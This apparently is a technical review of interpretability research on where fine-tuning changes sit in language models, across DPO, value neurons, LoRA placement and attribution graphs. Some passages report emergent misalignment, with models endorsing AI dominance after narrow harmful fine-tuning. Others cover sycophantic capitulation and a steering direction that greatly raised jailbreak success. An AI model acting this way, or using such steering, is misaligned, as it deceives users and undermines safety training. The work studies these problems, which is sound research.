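loss = −log σ(β log [π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)] − β log [π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)])

Here π is a continuation's probability under the model being trained, π₀ is its probability under the original model, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the preferred continuation becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the original model. After training on pairs of non-toxic and toxic continuations, the model had a toxicity score of 0.208.

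After DPO, the toxic value vectors were still there and the weights had barely changed, but the toxic neurons were less active on the same prompts. Lee and colleagues attribute this to tiny weight changes in many layers, which add up to an offset that moves the residual stream away from the inputs that activate the toxic neurons. On this account, DPO bypasses the model's ability to produce toxic text without removing it, and someone could undo the training by reactivating the neurons.

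Lee and colleagues made one comparison between MLP and attention layers. For 295 prompts that originally led to a particular swear word, they applied the unembedding matrix after every attention layer and every MLP layer. The largest increases in the word's probability all came from MLP layers. This is evidence about which layers raise the word's probability, but it doesn't show which weights caused the effect of DPO. Attention layers also add to the residual stream, so they could have produced part of the offset.

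If DPO works by making toxic neurons less active, making only those neurons less active should reduce toxicity about as much as DPO does. Yang and colleagues, whose co-authors include Lee, tested this in four models. They selected the 256 neurons whose value vectors were most closely aligned with a toxicity probe, and set their activations in the original model to their average level after DPO. They later did the same with four much larger groups of neurons. The table shows the toxicity scores.

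| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Only 256 toxic neurons changed | All four groups changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, DPO lowered the toxicity score by 0.255, while changing the 256 toxic neurons lowered it by 0.008, about 3% as much. The share was 2.5% in Gemma, 16.5% in Mistral and 24% in GPT-2 Medium, the model Lee and colleagues had studied. Their explanation therefore accounted for at most about a quarter of DPO's effect in these models.

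### Four groups that contain half of all neurons

A neuron contributes m × t to toxicity, where m is its activation and t is the component of its value vector along the toxicity direction. Yang and colleagues selected every neuron whose contribution fell during DPO and divided them into four groups by whether t was positive ("toxic-aligned") or negative ("anti-toxic") and whether m was positive or negative before training. In Llama-3.1-8B, the groups are about equal in size and together contain 239,460 neurons, or 52% of the model's MLP neurons.

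After DPO, toxic-aligned neurons became less active and anti-toxic neurons became more active. This pattern follows from how the researchers selected the neurons, so it isn't a discovery about DPO. They chose neurons for which m × t fell, where m is the neuron's activation and t is its value vector's alignment with toxicity. The value vectors hardly changed, so t stayed about the same, and m × t could fall only if m fell where t was positive or rose where t was negative.

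The size of the groups isn't surprising either, because about half of the neurons would have ended up contributing less to toxicity even if every activation had drifted up or down at random. Changing only those neurons leaves out the shifts that increased toxicity. Yang and colleagues think this is probably why their intervention reduced toxicity by more than DPO did in GPT-2 Medium and Mistral. The results are convincing evidence that DPO doesn't depend on a few toxic neurons, but weaker evidence that the four groups are a distinct mechanism.

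The groups also don't contribute independently. Llama has about 61,000 toxic-aligned neurons with positive activations, the type Lee and colleagues had in mind. Changing all of them lowered the toxicity score only to 0.488, the same as changing the 256 most toxic neurons. Also changing the anti-toxic neurons with negative activations lowered the score to 0.465, adding the toxic-aligned neurons with negative activations lowered it to 0.391, and adding the last group lowered it to 0.278. The size of each drop may depend on the order, because each group was changed on top of the earlier ones.

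Yang and colleagues also built an intervention that needs no DPO-trained model. It changes the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each. The intervention lowers the activations of toxic-aligned neurons when they are positive, and shifts those of the other neurons in whichever direction reduces toxicity. In Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered the toxicity score to 0.241, the same as DPO. Very small changes can therefore have a large effect if enough neurons share them. But matching DPO's result doesn't show that DPO works this way, just as a successful edit doesn't show where a fact was stored.

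Yang and colleagues corrected Lee and colleagues' account, but they also searched only MLP neurons. Some of the drop in the neurons' activity could come from changes to attention weights, as happened with refusal in the study by Cao and colleagues.

Researchers could run the two-by-two comparison of attention and MLP layers on the models from before and after DPO, once with activations and once with weights. The activation comparison would show how much of the reduction in toxicity passes through each kind of layer, and the weight comparison would show which weight changes produce it.

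### How researchers select value neurons

Studies of values often start from the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who classified the values that people hold across cultures. In *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use four broad categories from it: openness to change, self-transcendence, conservation (which covers values such as tradition and security) and self-enhancement. Their method, ValueLocate, asks a model to answer questions about everyday dilemmas after reading a description of someone who holds a certain value, or of someone who holds the opposite. For each MLP neuron, they calculate

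δ = p⁺ − p⁻

where p⁺ is the share of prompts with the value on which the neuron has a positive activation, and p⁻ is the share of prompts with the opposite value. If a neuron is active on 54% of the first kind and 50% of the second, δ is 4 percentage points. Su and colleagues count it as a value neuron if the difference is at least 3 points in either direction.

In Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than 0.4% of the neurons met this criterion, or at most 57 of the 14,336 in a layer. Most were in the middle layers, around layer 15. Su and colleagues conclude that a small subset of neurons strongly influences the model's values.

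But the figure of 0.4% depends on the 3-point threshold. That threshold was chosen because text quality levelled off there while the edits still had a strong effect, so it reflects what suits editing. A lower threshold would have given more value neurons. Dai and colleagues' count of about four knowledge neurons per fact depended on a similar choice.

To test the neurons, Su and colleagues changed their activations while the model answered new questions. To strengthen a value, they multiplied the activations of the neurons that favour it by 1 + γδ, usually with γ = 2, and removed any positive activation from the neurons that oppose it. With γ = 2, the multiplier for a neuron with a δ of 4 points is only 1.08. Suppression is a much larger change because it can switch a neuron off completely.

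A judge model then rated from 1 to 5 how strongly the answers expressed the value. For openness to change in Llama-3.1-8B, the average rating was 4.68, compared with 4.42 for the best of three other methods for finding neurons. Editing the same number of random neurons made no substantial difference.

The selected neurons therefore affect which values the model expresses, although the control group again contained only MLP neurons. Su and colleagues justify looking in MLP neurons by citing work by Geva, Dai, Meng and their colleagues, which studied text patterns and facts but not values.

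### Values with and without instructions

ValueLocate tells the model which value to adopt, so it may not reveal the values the model expresses by default. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) compare the two cases for ten of Schwartz's values. They call a value "intrinsic" if the model expresses it without a value-related system prompt and "prompted" if a system prompt asks for it. They collected answers to 26,334 real user queries under both conditions and had GPT-4o-mini label whether each answer expressed a given value. For each condition, they subtracted the average residual stream of answers that didn't express the value from the average for answers that did, which gave an intrinsic and a prompted vector for every value.

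Steering Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the intrinsic vectors raised its scores on a questionnaire with a six-point scale by an average of 1.74 points, and steering with the prompted vectors raised them by 2.21. Han and colleagues then removed each vector's component along the other. What remained of the intrinsic vectors raised scores by only 0.47 points, while what remained of the prompted vectors raised them by 1.62. So a prompt adds a good deal that the model's default expression of the same value doesn't contain.

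Much of this addition seems to have little to do with values. The differences between the prompted and intrinsic vectors pointed in similar directions for all ten values. Steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along the average difference made it more obedient in general. Combined with system prompts that encourage harmful answers, this steering raised the success rate of attacks on the AdvBench test from 13.3% to 97.2%. It also improved compliance in some translation tasks, such as those with instructions about grammatical gender.

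This only partly affects how we should interpret ValueLocate. Both conditions that Su and colleagues compare include a description to follow, so the effect of following instructions in general should mostly cancel out. They also told the model that wrote the descriptions not to name the value directly, which makes it less likely that the neurons merely respond to a keyword. But the neurons that produce a value when a prompt requests it may differ from those that produce it by default.

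Han and colleagues find neurons of both types, as well as shared ones. They project each neuron's value vector onto the plane containing the intrinsic and prompted vectors, and keep the neurons with the longest projections. They label a neuron "shared", "intrinsic-unique" or "prompted-unique" if its projection is within 30 degrees of the corresponding axis. Increasing the activations of any of the three types could strengthen a value, but the shared neurons often had the largest effect.

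The intrinsic and prompted vectors come from the residual stream, so they include whatever attention layers have added. Han and colleagues restrict their analysis to MLP neurons only when they trace the vectors back to parts of the model. Their geometric method could cover attention too, since a head's output matrix determines the directions in which the head can write. The comparison would have to use whole heads, because the individual columns of that matrix have no fixed meaning. One can rotate them and adjust the value matrix to compensate without changing what the head does.

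These two value studies and Yang and colleagues' study of DPO did not test attention as a possible location. Their results are therefore compatible with attention accounting for anything from a very small share of the effect to most of it.

### Sycophancy and truthfulness in attention heads

Research on sycophancy compares attention and MLP layers more directly. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B factual questions, then replied with something like "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Gemma changed 40.7% of its correct answers to incorrect ones, and Llama changed 51.7%.

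Genadi and colleagues trained linear probes to detect this kind of sycophancy from the model's activations. In Gemma, accuracy reached 99.6% in the residual stream and 97.3% in MLP outputs. Only a few attention heads gave high accuracy, mostly in the middle layers. They then used the directions the probes found to steer the models away from sycophancy. The table shows how often the answer was correct after the user's challenge.

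| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 48.1% | 48.2% |
| Random direction in attention heads | 42.7% | 39.0% |
| Random direction in MLP outputs | 45.1% | 42.0% |
| Probe direction in attention heads | 53.6% | 49.3% |
| Probe direction in MLP outputs | 39.6% | 39.8% |
| Probe direction in the residual stream | 46.9% | 39.0% |

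The probe on MLP outputs detected sycophancy almost perfectly, but its direction was no use for preventing it, and in both models a random direction worked better. This is one of the clearest examples of decoding and steering leading to different conclusions about the same layers. Random directions raised accuracy by as much as 4.8 points, so gains of that size are weak evidence that a learned direction works. Steering the attention heads raised accuracy by 11.0 points in Gemma and 12.1 in Llama, although in Llama the simple instruction did almost as well.

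This comparison is fairer than one that uses equal coefficients on vectors of different lengths, because Genadi and colleagues gave every probe direction a length of one before scaling it. But they searched over both the number of heads and the steering strength, and the selected heads could be in several layers, while they mostly steered MLP outputs one layer at a time. When they steered several MLP layers together in Llama, accuracy after the challenge fell from 41.5% with one layer to 36.0% with four. That test used a single fixed strength, which may have been too high for four layers at once.

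The selected heads attend strongly to the user's expression of doubt just before the model answers. As with prompted personas, this makes the heads a good place to intervene, but the tendency to give in to doubt could still be stored in the MLP layers that process the heads' output.

Genadi and colleagues found little overlap between their directions and the truthfulness directions that earlier research had identified in attention heads. They infer that factual accuracy and resistance to pressure depend on related but distinct mechanisms.

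*The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) looks for attention heads that help a model stay faithful to the text it has been given, and reports that related models inherit these heads. It trains a separate linear probe on each head's output at the last token of an answer. Because it probes only attention heads, it can't show whether attention or MLP layers matter more, and an MLP-only search has the same limitation.

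The choice of measure also matters, even among heads. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) compares attention patterns under prompts for three types of sycophantic persona. One head in layer 22 responded almost identically to all three, with the share of its attention on the persona description rising by 22 to 23 percentage points. A head in layer 26 changed its attention pattern more than any other, but removing it barely affected the model's answers. A study that ranked heads only by change in attention would have put that head first.

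## What can adapters placed only on MLP layers show about fine-tuning?

Searching a finished model for heads or neurons isn't the only way to study where a model keeps what it has learned. Before fine-tuning starts, an engineer can decide which weights it may change, and then see how much the model learns. LoRA adapters make this easy. For a frozen weight matrix W with m rows and n columns, the adapted matrix is

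W′ = W + γBA

where the thin matrices B (m × r) and A (r × n) form the adapter, r is its rank and γ is a constant. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as it did before.

With a rank of one, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so for an input x the adapter adds γ(a · x)b to the matrix's output. This resembles an MLP neuron without the nonlinear function, since it adds a fixed vector in proportion to how well the input matches one direction.

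Each block of Llama-3.1-8B has seven matrices that could receive an adapter, four in the attention layer and three in the MLP layer. Fact editors usually changed only MLP matrices, but the 2021 paper that introduced LoRA recommended adapting only the attention matrices, and many papers did so for years afterward.

### MLP-only adapters can match adapters on every layer

John Schulman and colleagues tested this advice in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). They put adapters on the attention matrices, the MLP matrices or both, in Llama-3.1-8B and in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model. The training data included the instruction-following dataset Tulu3 and part of OpenThoughts3, a dataset of reasoning transcripts. They also trained models with reinforcement learning on maths problems.

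MLP-only adapters did about as well as adapters on every layer, and attention-only adapters did clearly worse. Adapter size doesn't explain this. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention-only adapters of rank 256 did worse than MLP-only adapters of rank 128, even though they have slightly more trainable parameters (about 0.25 billion versus 0.24 billion). The researchers also tried a range of learning rates for each placement, which matters because a badly chosen rate can make a good placement look poor.

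Thinking Machines suggests an explanation based on gradients. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the log-probability of token i with respect to all the model's weights. A small training step on token j moves the weights by ηgⱼ, where η is the learning rate, so the log-probability of token i changes by about

η gᵢ · gⱼ = η (attention part of gᵢ · gⱼ + MLP part of gᵢ · gⱼ)

The dot product is a sum over all the weights, so the layers with the most weights will usually contribute most to it. If every weight contributed equally on average, MLP layers would supply 81% of the sum in Llama-3.1-8B. MLP-only adapters keep most of this sum, so they should learn much as full fine-tuning does, whereas attention-only adapters lose most of it. The approximation holds only for small amounts of fine-tuning. Size alone also can't explain the difference between the adapters, because if the attention layers' share were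 just a scaled-down copy of the full sum, a higher learning rate would make up for it.

This explanation depends on how many weights a layer has, not on what they store, so it would apply equally to facts, manners or mathematics. The experiments are a good reason to put adapters on MLP layers, but they are weak evidence that MLP layers already held the relevant knowledge.

### Other placement studies give less uniform results

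An even narrower placement can work. *Rethinking Adapter Placement* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) put a single adapter on the output matrix of an early MLP layer. To choose that matrix, the paper scored every attention and MLP matrix by its average squared gradient divided by the width of its input. One matrix stood out in each model, in layer 6 of Qwen3-8B and layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (counting from 0). In Qwen3-8B, it accounted for 15% to 18% of the total score across 252 matrices.

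After instruction training, Llama averaged 61.8 on six tests with this single adapter and 58.2 with adapters on every layer. It had averaged 61.0 before this training, so most of the single adapter's advantage came from avoiding the drop in scores seen with adapters on every layer. The adapted matrix had the highest score before training began, and it was the same one for all four training datasets. Because the choice of matrix doesn't depend on the skill being trained, it can't show where the model stores that skill.

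Zhang and colleagues also compared other placements in Llama on seven tests:

| Where they put adapters | Average score |
|---|---|
| MLP output matrix, layer 1 | 63.0 |
| Attention value matrix, layer 0 | 61.0 |
| Attention output matrix, layer 11 | 55.8 |
| All attention matrices | 60.2 |
| All MLP matrices | 60.1 |

Attention-only and MLP-only adapters tie in the last two rows, but the model averaged about 60.0 on the same seven tests before fine-tuning, so neither placement changed the average much. The tie therefore doesn't clearly contradict Thinking Machines, which measured how well the models predicted text like their training data. That measures learning more directly than general benchmarks do.

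*Where Should LoRA Go?* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) found that attention-only adapters outperformed MLP-only ones in two small hybrid models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Falcon-H1-0.5B. These models combine attention with recurrent components that also carry information between tokens. After training on school maths problems, the Qwen model solved 39.8% of test problems with attention-only adapters and 38.3% with MLP-only ones. For Falcon, the figures were 55.5% and 50.8%. In both models, the attention adapters had less than half as many trainable parameters as the MLP adapters.

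The Qwen difference amounts to at most four test problems, because the test had no more than 256. Borobia and colleagues also trained each version only once and used the same learning rate for every placement. The Qwen model with adapters on both attention and MLP layers solved only 14.8% of the problems, half as many as before training, although each kind of adapter had helped on its own. The two sets of changes could have conflicted, or the learning rate could have been too high for the combination.

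### Where does training put the change when it can choose?

The layers where adapters work well are not necessarily the ones that ordinary training changes. In the toy model of attention and MLP strength, changing either module alone could produce the full output, but ordinary training changed both. To find out where changes occur when training isn't restricted to one module, researchers can put adapters on every matrix and remove some of them after training.

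In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained rank-one adapters on all the attention and MLP matrices of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using 1,000 reasoning transcripts from DeepSeek's R1 model. On three tests of competition maths and graduate-level science, the adapters recovered 73% to 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

In *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, Shao and Wu (2025) trained the same model on a similar set of 1,000 examples but came to a different conclusion. They hypothesize that the attention output matrix W_O is the most important module for reasoning. In one experiment, they trained only W_O, the token embeddings, the unembedding matrix and the normalization weights.

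| Model version | AIME 2024 (maths) | MATH500 (maths) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues: no adapters | 23.3% | 83.4% | 49.0% |
| All rank-one adapters | 50.0% | 91.0% | 58.1% |
| Attention adapters removed | 36.7% | 90.0% | 51.5% |
| MLP adapters removed | 13.3% | 84.4% | 50.5% |
| Shao and Wu: before training | 16.7% | 83.6% | 48.5% |
| Embeddings and unembedding trained | 20.0% | 75.6% | 44.4% |
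| The same plus W_O | 36.7% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| All weights trained | 36.7% | 90.6% | 59.1% |

In Ward and colleagues' experiment, removing the MLP adapters lowered scores more than removing the other kind on every test, though the difference on science questions was only one percentage point. On MATH500, the losses from removing each kind separately add up to exactly the total gain of 7.6 points. On AIME 2024, they add up to 50 points, although the total gain was only 26.7. The two kinds of adapter seem to depend on each other on AIME 2024, but that test has just 30 questions.

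Shao and Wu's results show that training W_O, the attention output matrix, can produce most of the improvement in maths but less than half of it in science. They didn't train a version with only the MLP weights, so their results can't show that training W_O works better than training those weights. The two studies are compatible if training W_O alone can teach reasoning but training all the weights relies more on the MLP layers.

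Comparing weights supports a larger role for attention. Shao and Wu compared public reasoning models with their base versions and found that W_O, the attention output matrix, had changed more than any other type of matrix in every model size except the smallest, where it came second. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, it had changed at least twice as much as any other type. As with refusal, though, a large change in weights needn't have a large effect on behaviour.

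A layer's output can change even when its weights haven't, so a changed output doesn't show that training changed the layer itself. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) put adapters only on the query, key and value matrices, then intervened on the output of each attention and MLP layer and measured how the predictions shifted. MLP layers accounted for 58.4% of the measured effect, with little variation across four datasets, although training hadn't changed any MLP weights. Their outputs changed because the modified attention layers gave them different inputs.

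### How transcoder adapters isolate changes in MLP layers

In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) try to describe what changed in the MLP layers of a model that has already been fine-tuned. They use transcoder adapters, small networks that each run alongside a base MLP layer and learn to supply whatever the tuned MLP layer does differently. Despite the name, these are not LoRA adapters. The main example compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it, and they also study a pair of 32-billion-parameter models.

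The researchers build a replacement model in three steps:

1. They take the tuned reasoning model and keep its attention layers, embeddings and other non-MLP weights.
2. They replace every MLP layer with the corresponding one from the base model.
3. They add a transcoder adapter T to each of these MLP layers and train only the adapters.

If h is the residual stream entering a block, the replacement model computes

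h′ = h + Attn_tuned(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP_base(h′) + T(h′)

where T(x) = W_dec ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec. The function ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so each of the 8,192 features in a layer is either inactive or adds its own fixed vector. Training rewards the adapters for matching the tuned model's predictions and internal states, and penalizes them for using many features at once. The training data were 50,000 reasoning transcripts.

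Hu and colleagues measure how closely a model imitates the tuned one by counting how often the two disagree about the most likely next token. They compute this "top-1 error" over 5 million tokens of text generated by the tuned 7B model.

| Model | Top-1 error |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Hybrid: tuned attention, base MLPs | 28.5% |
| Hybrid with adapters, 0.1 active features per token | 13.6% |
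| Hybrid with adapters, 10 active features per token | 9.2% |
| Hybrid with retrained MLPs | 8.5% |

The last row shows roughly the best result to expect from changing the MLP layers with this training data. Using the tuned model's own MLP weights would bring the error to zero, but even full retraining can't quite reproduce those weights because the reasoning transcripts came from a different model. The adapters come close to the last row's result with very few active features.

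Many MLP-only studies lack a control like the hybrid. The replacement model contains tuned attention, so without the hybrid we couldn't tell whether its success came from the adapters or from attention. Tuned attention and the other non-MLP weights lower the error by 10.7 percentage points on their own, and the adapters lower it by a further 15 to 19 points.

The hybrid also hardly reasons. It averaged 29.4% on four tests with answers of about 1,200 tokens, while a replacement model with adapters averaged 55.2% with answers of about 7,200 tokens. To test whether a simple mismatch between the parts was the cause, Hu and colleagues gave the hybrid worked examples and retrained its normalization weights. Neither made it reason. But 32% of its answers became repetitive text, compared with 0.2% for the tuned model, so some incompatibility probably remains.

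The adapters also make it possible to trace reasoning models' habit of writing "Wait" and reconsidering an answer. Hu and colleagues linked this habit to 5,623 features, or 2.5% of the total. Some promote words such as "Wait", and the others are active only on the prompt's formatting tokens. Adding both groups to the hybrid produced about 5.5 "Waits" per 1,000 tokens, the same rate as with all the adapter features. Adding only the word-promoting features produced 1.5, and adding only the formatting features produced 0.2.

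But only attention can carry a feature's effect from a formatting token to a word thousands of tokens later, and in this experiment the attention layers were the ones tuned. The 5,623 features are therefore enough to produce hesitation only when combined with attention weights that fine-tuning may also have changed.

### What would tuned MLPs do with base attention?

The hybrid shows that changes outside the MLP layers aren't enough to make the model reason. It doesn't show that changes to the MLP layers are enough. In terms of the earlier two-by-two comparison, one combination is missing:

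| | Base MLPs | Tuned MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Base attention | 39.2% | Not tested |
| Tuned attention | 28.5% | 0% |

If tuned MLPs with base attention had an error of 10.7%, the effects of the two sets of changes would simply add up, and the MLP changes would account for 28.5 of the 39.2 points. If the error were 35%, the MLP changes alone would remove only 4.2 points, and 24.3 points would depend on having both sets. The published results fit either case. Hu and colleagues test several variants of the hybrid in their appendix, but all of them have tuned attention. They acknowledge that their method does not explain the changes to attention.

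Shao and Wu come closest to testing the missing combination. They replaced the MLP weights of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with those of the reasoning model that DeepSeek had made from it. The resulting model repeated phrases about walking speeds and solved none of the AIME problems. Replacing only W_O instead raised the original model's score from 6.7% to 20.0%, close to the reasoning model's 23.3%. The gain was only four problems, though, and the same swap did not notably improve 7-billion-parameter models. Transplanting MLP weights still made performance considerably worse at that size.

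So neither tuned attention nor tuned MLPs seem able to produce good reasoning alone, at least in the 7B models. This suggests that the two interact strongly, but a crude swap can also fail just because the parts are no longer compatible. In the refusal transplants, MLP weights alone transferred most refusals, so such a swap doesn't always break a model. A fairer version of the missing test would combine tuned MLPs with base attention and train a sparse correction for the attention layers. Hu and colleagues suggest building such a correction, but to describe attention changes rather than to make this comparison.

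### Broad misalignment from a rank-one adapter

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples can change a model's behaviour in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, describe a model that learned to write insecure code and then endorsed AI dominance and extremist politics. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) showed that rank-one adapters on an MLP matrix are enough to produce the effect. Soligo and colleagues also found that models trained on different harmful data had similar internal directions for misalignment, and that these directions could be used to suppress it.

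A rank-one adapter on an MLP layer's output matrix is convenient to study because it always adds the same vector b to the residual stream, and only the strength varies between tokens. Researchers can therefore treat the adapter almost like a steering vector. The same is true of a rank-one adapter on an attention layer's output matrix, so this convenience isn't a reason to choose MLP layers over attention layers.

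Emergent misalignment itself has held up better than some claims about how it develops. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced it by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad financial advice, both with a single rank-one adapter and with rank-32 adapters on all the usual matrices. Turner and colleagues had reported a sharp transition during training, in which the adapter's direction suddenly rotates. When Rao and colleagues alternated between harmful and safe data, they saw a sudden rotation in the first phase but not in later ones, and such rotations didn't consistently coincide with changes in behaviour.

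Even if an MLP adapter can produce misalignment, we don't know whether attention contributes when training can change both. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) examined attention in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct that had adapters on both kinds of layer. For each version, they selected the five attention heads that did most to push the base model's internal state towards misalignment. They then replaced those heads' outputs with the base model's while the tuned model wrote its answers.

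| Harmful training data | No heads replaced | Five selected heads | Five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The percentages are the share of answers that were misaligned but coherent. The random heads came from the same layers as the selected ones, which makes them a good control. However, the test used only nine prompts. Three of the five heads were the same in all three models.

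These heads matter, but changes to their weights may not have caused the misalignment. A head's output also reflects the effects of MLP adapters in earlier layers, so replacing it removes both the change in the head and any misleading signal the head was passing on. Restoring only the heads' weights would separate these two effects. Repeating the output replacement in a model with a single MLP adapter would also help, because every head in that model still has its original weights.

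None of these studies trained attention-only adapters on the same harmful data, so they can't show whether attention adapters would produce the same results. Attention-only adapters weakened refusal in at least some of the models Cao and colleagues studied, but weaker refusal isn't the same as giving harmful answers to harmless questions.

Adapters and full fine-tuning can also produce different behavior from the same data. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that training on insecure code made Qwen2.5-32B broadly misaligned with rank-32 adapters, but not with full fine-tuning. The adapters moved the model's internal state towards a direction associated with a misaligned persona, while full fine-tuning moved it away. In this case, studying the adapters couldn't show where full fine-tuning stores misalignment, because full fine-tuning didn't produce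 any. Other researchers have induced emergent misalignment with full fine-tuning in Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-3-12B, but they used openly harmful text instead of code with hidden flaws.

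## What do attribution methods miss when they cover only MLP layers?

Attribution methods look for the causes of a model's existing behavior without changing the model. An attribution graph traces an answer back through the model's internal features to the words of the prompt, and an influence function traces it back to training examples. The best-known attribution graphs include the information that attention heads move between tokens, but not why the heads attend where they do. The main influence studies of large language models leave out how training changed the attention weights.

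### How transcoders make MLP layers traceable

Attribution graphs usually trace an answer through the features of transcoders, which, unlike the transcoder adapters for reasoning models, imitate whole MLP layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a "cross-layer" version, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x_k is the residual stream at layer k, the features at that layer have activations

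a_k = JumpReLU(E_k x_k)

and the imitation of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_k D_kℓ a_k, for all k up to ℓ

E_k and D_kℓ are learned matrices, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training brings ŷ_ℓ close to the real MLP output and penalizes using many features at once.

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained such transcoders for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million features for Haiku. When they replaced all the MLP layers of the small model with its largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. They had excluded easy prompts, on which the original model was at least 80% confident. The original attention layers kept running, so the transcoder alone did not produce these matches.

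To explain a single prompt, they build a closer approximation. They add back the transcoder's error at each layer and freeze the normalization and the attention patterns (the weights that each head assigns to earlier positions) at the values observed on that prompt. The approximation then gives exactly the same output as the original model, but they built it to do so, so the match isn't evidence that both work by the same mechanism. As a separate check, they change features in the original model and find that the effects generally agree with the graph's predictions, with some deviations.

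The nodes of the graph are mainly active features, input tokens and possible outputs. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the strength

A = a_s × w

where a_s is the activation of the source and w adds up all the linear routes from s to t, including routes through attention heads. If a feature has an activation of 3 and w is 0.5, it contributes 1.5 to the target's input. Ameisen and colleagues then prune the graph, which typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the behaviour explained.

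### What frozen attention patterns leave out

A feature at an earlier position can affect an attention head's output by changing either the information the head reads there or the weight it gives that position. The head multiplies the two, so its output isn't a linear function of the features. Freezing the attention weights makes the output linear, which lets the graph divide credit exactly, but it also removes the effect that features have by changing those weights.

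One of Anthropic's test prompts asks what year World War II ended and offers three options: (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B". In the original attribution graph, the main explanation was an edge from the "B" in the list of options to the "B" in the answer. This is correct, but it omits how the model selected that letter over the other two.

We can't answer this from the graph, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a head at the end of the prompt gives options A, B and C attention scores of 0, 2 and 0, and the 2 comes entirely from a feature that marks 1945 as correct. After the softmax, option B gets 79% of the attention and the others get 11% each. Without the feature, each option would get 33%, and the model could only guess. But if the feature affects only this score, its edge to the answer is zero, because the graph treats the 79% as a constant.

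Ameisen and colleagues found a probable case of this in their main example. They gave the small model the invented name "The National Digital Analytics Group" followed by an opening bracket and the letter N, and it completed the acronym with "DAG". The attribution graph shows clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the answer, but "National" has almost no influence. They suspect that the word matters mainly by changing where the attention heads attend. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) write in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that, for many prompts, the missing information "renders attribution graphs useless".

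### Tracing attention scores back to features

Kamath and colleagues fill this gap by also breaking down the attention scores, the dot products of queries and keys. If sparse autoencoders have already split the residual stream at the two positions into features, with αᵢ fᵢ as the parts on the query side and βⱼ gⱼ as the parts on the key side, then, leaving aside a scaling factor,

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ βⱼ (W_Q fᵢ · W_K gⱼ)

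plus terms for biases and for whatever the features fail to capture. Each term belongs to one pair of features, so researchers can list the pairs that did most to attract the head's attention. The method also calculates how much each head contributed to each edge, which Kamath and colleagues call a "head loading".

The researchers couldn't easily add head loadings to the original graphs, because an edge between distant layers may pass through many chains of heads. In a model with 25 heads per layer, a path across ten layers can go through any head or skip attention at each layer, which gives 26¹⁰, or about 140 trillion, possible routes. They therefore place features on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. As a result, the steps through MLP layers are no longer linear, and explanations of those steps may hold only for the prompt in question.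 They also tried training features on attention outputs and replacing attention layers with a "multi-token transcoder", whose features travel through combinations of heads, but both left larger errors.

On the multiple-choice prompt, the new method revealed a small group of heads that respond to "correct answer" features. These heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the prompt requires choosing between options. Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening the feature on the text of option B, strengthening it on another option, and tracking the model's answer.

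A second example gives cleaner evidence that attention scores can determine an answer. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph again showed only that the name came from its earlier occurrence. Kamath and colleagues selected between 3% and 10% of the model's heads and removed features for "name of an aunt or uncle" from the keys at "Sally". This changed the attention scores but not the information that the heads read from "Sally". Haiku then predicted generic names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". A graph with frozen attention patterns would predict no effect from this change.

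They needed to change so many heads partly because other heads compensated for the changes. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

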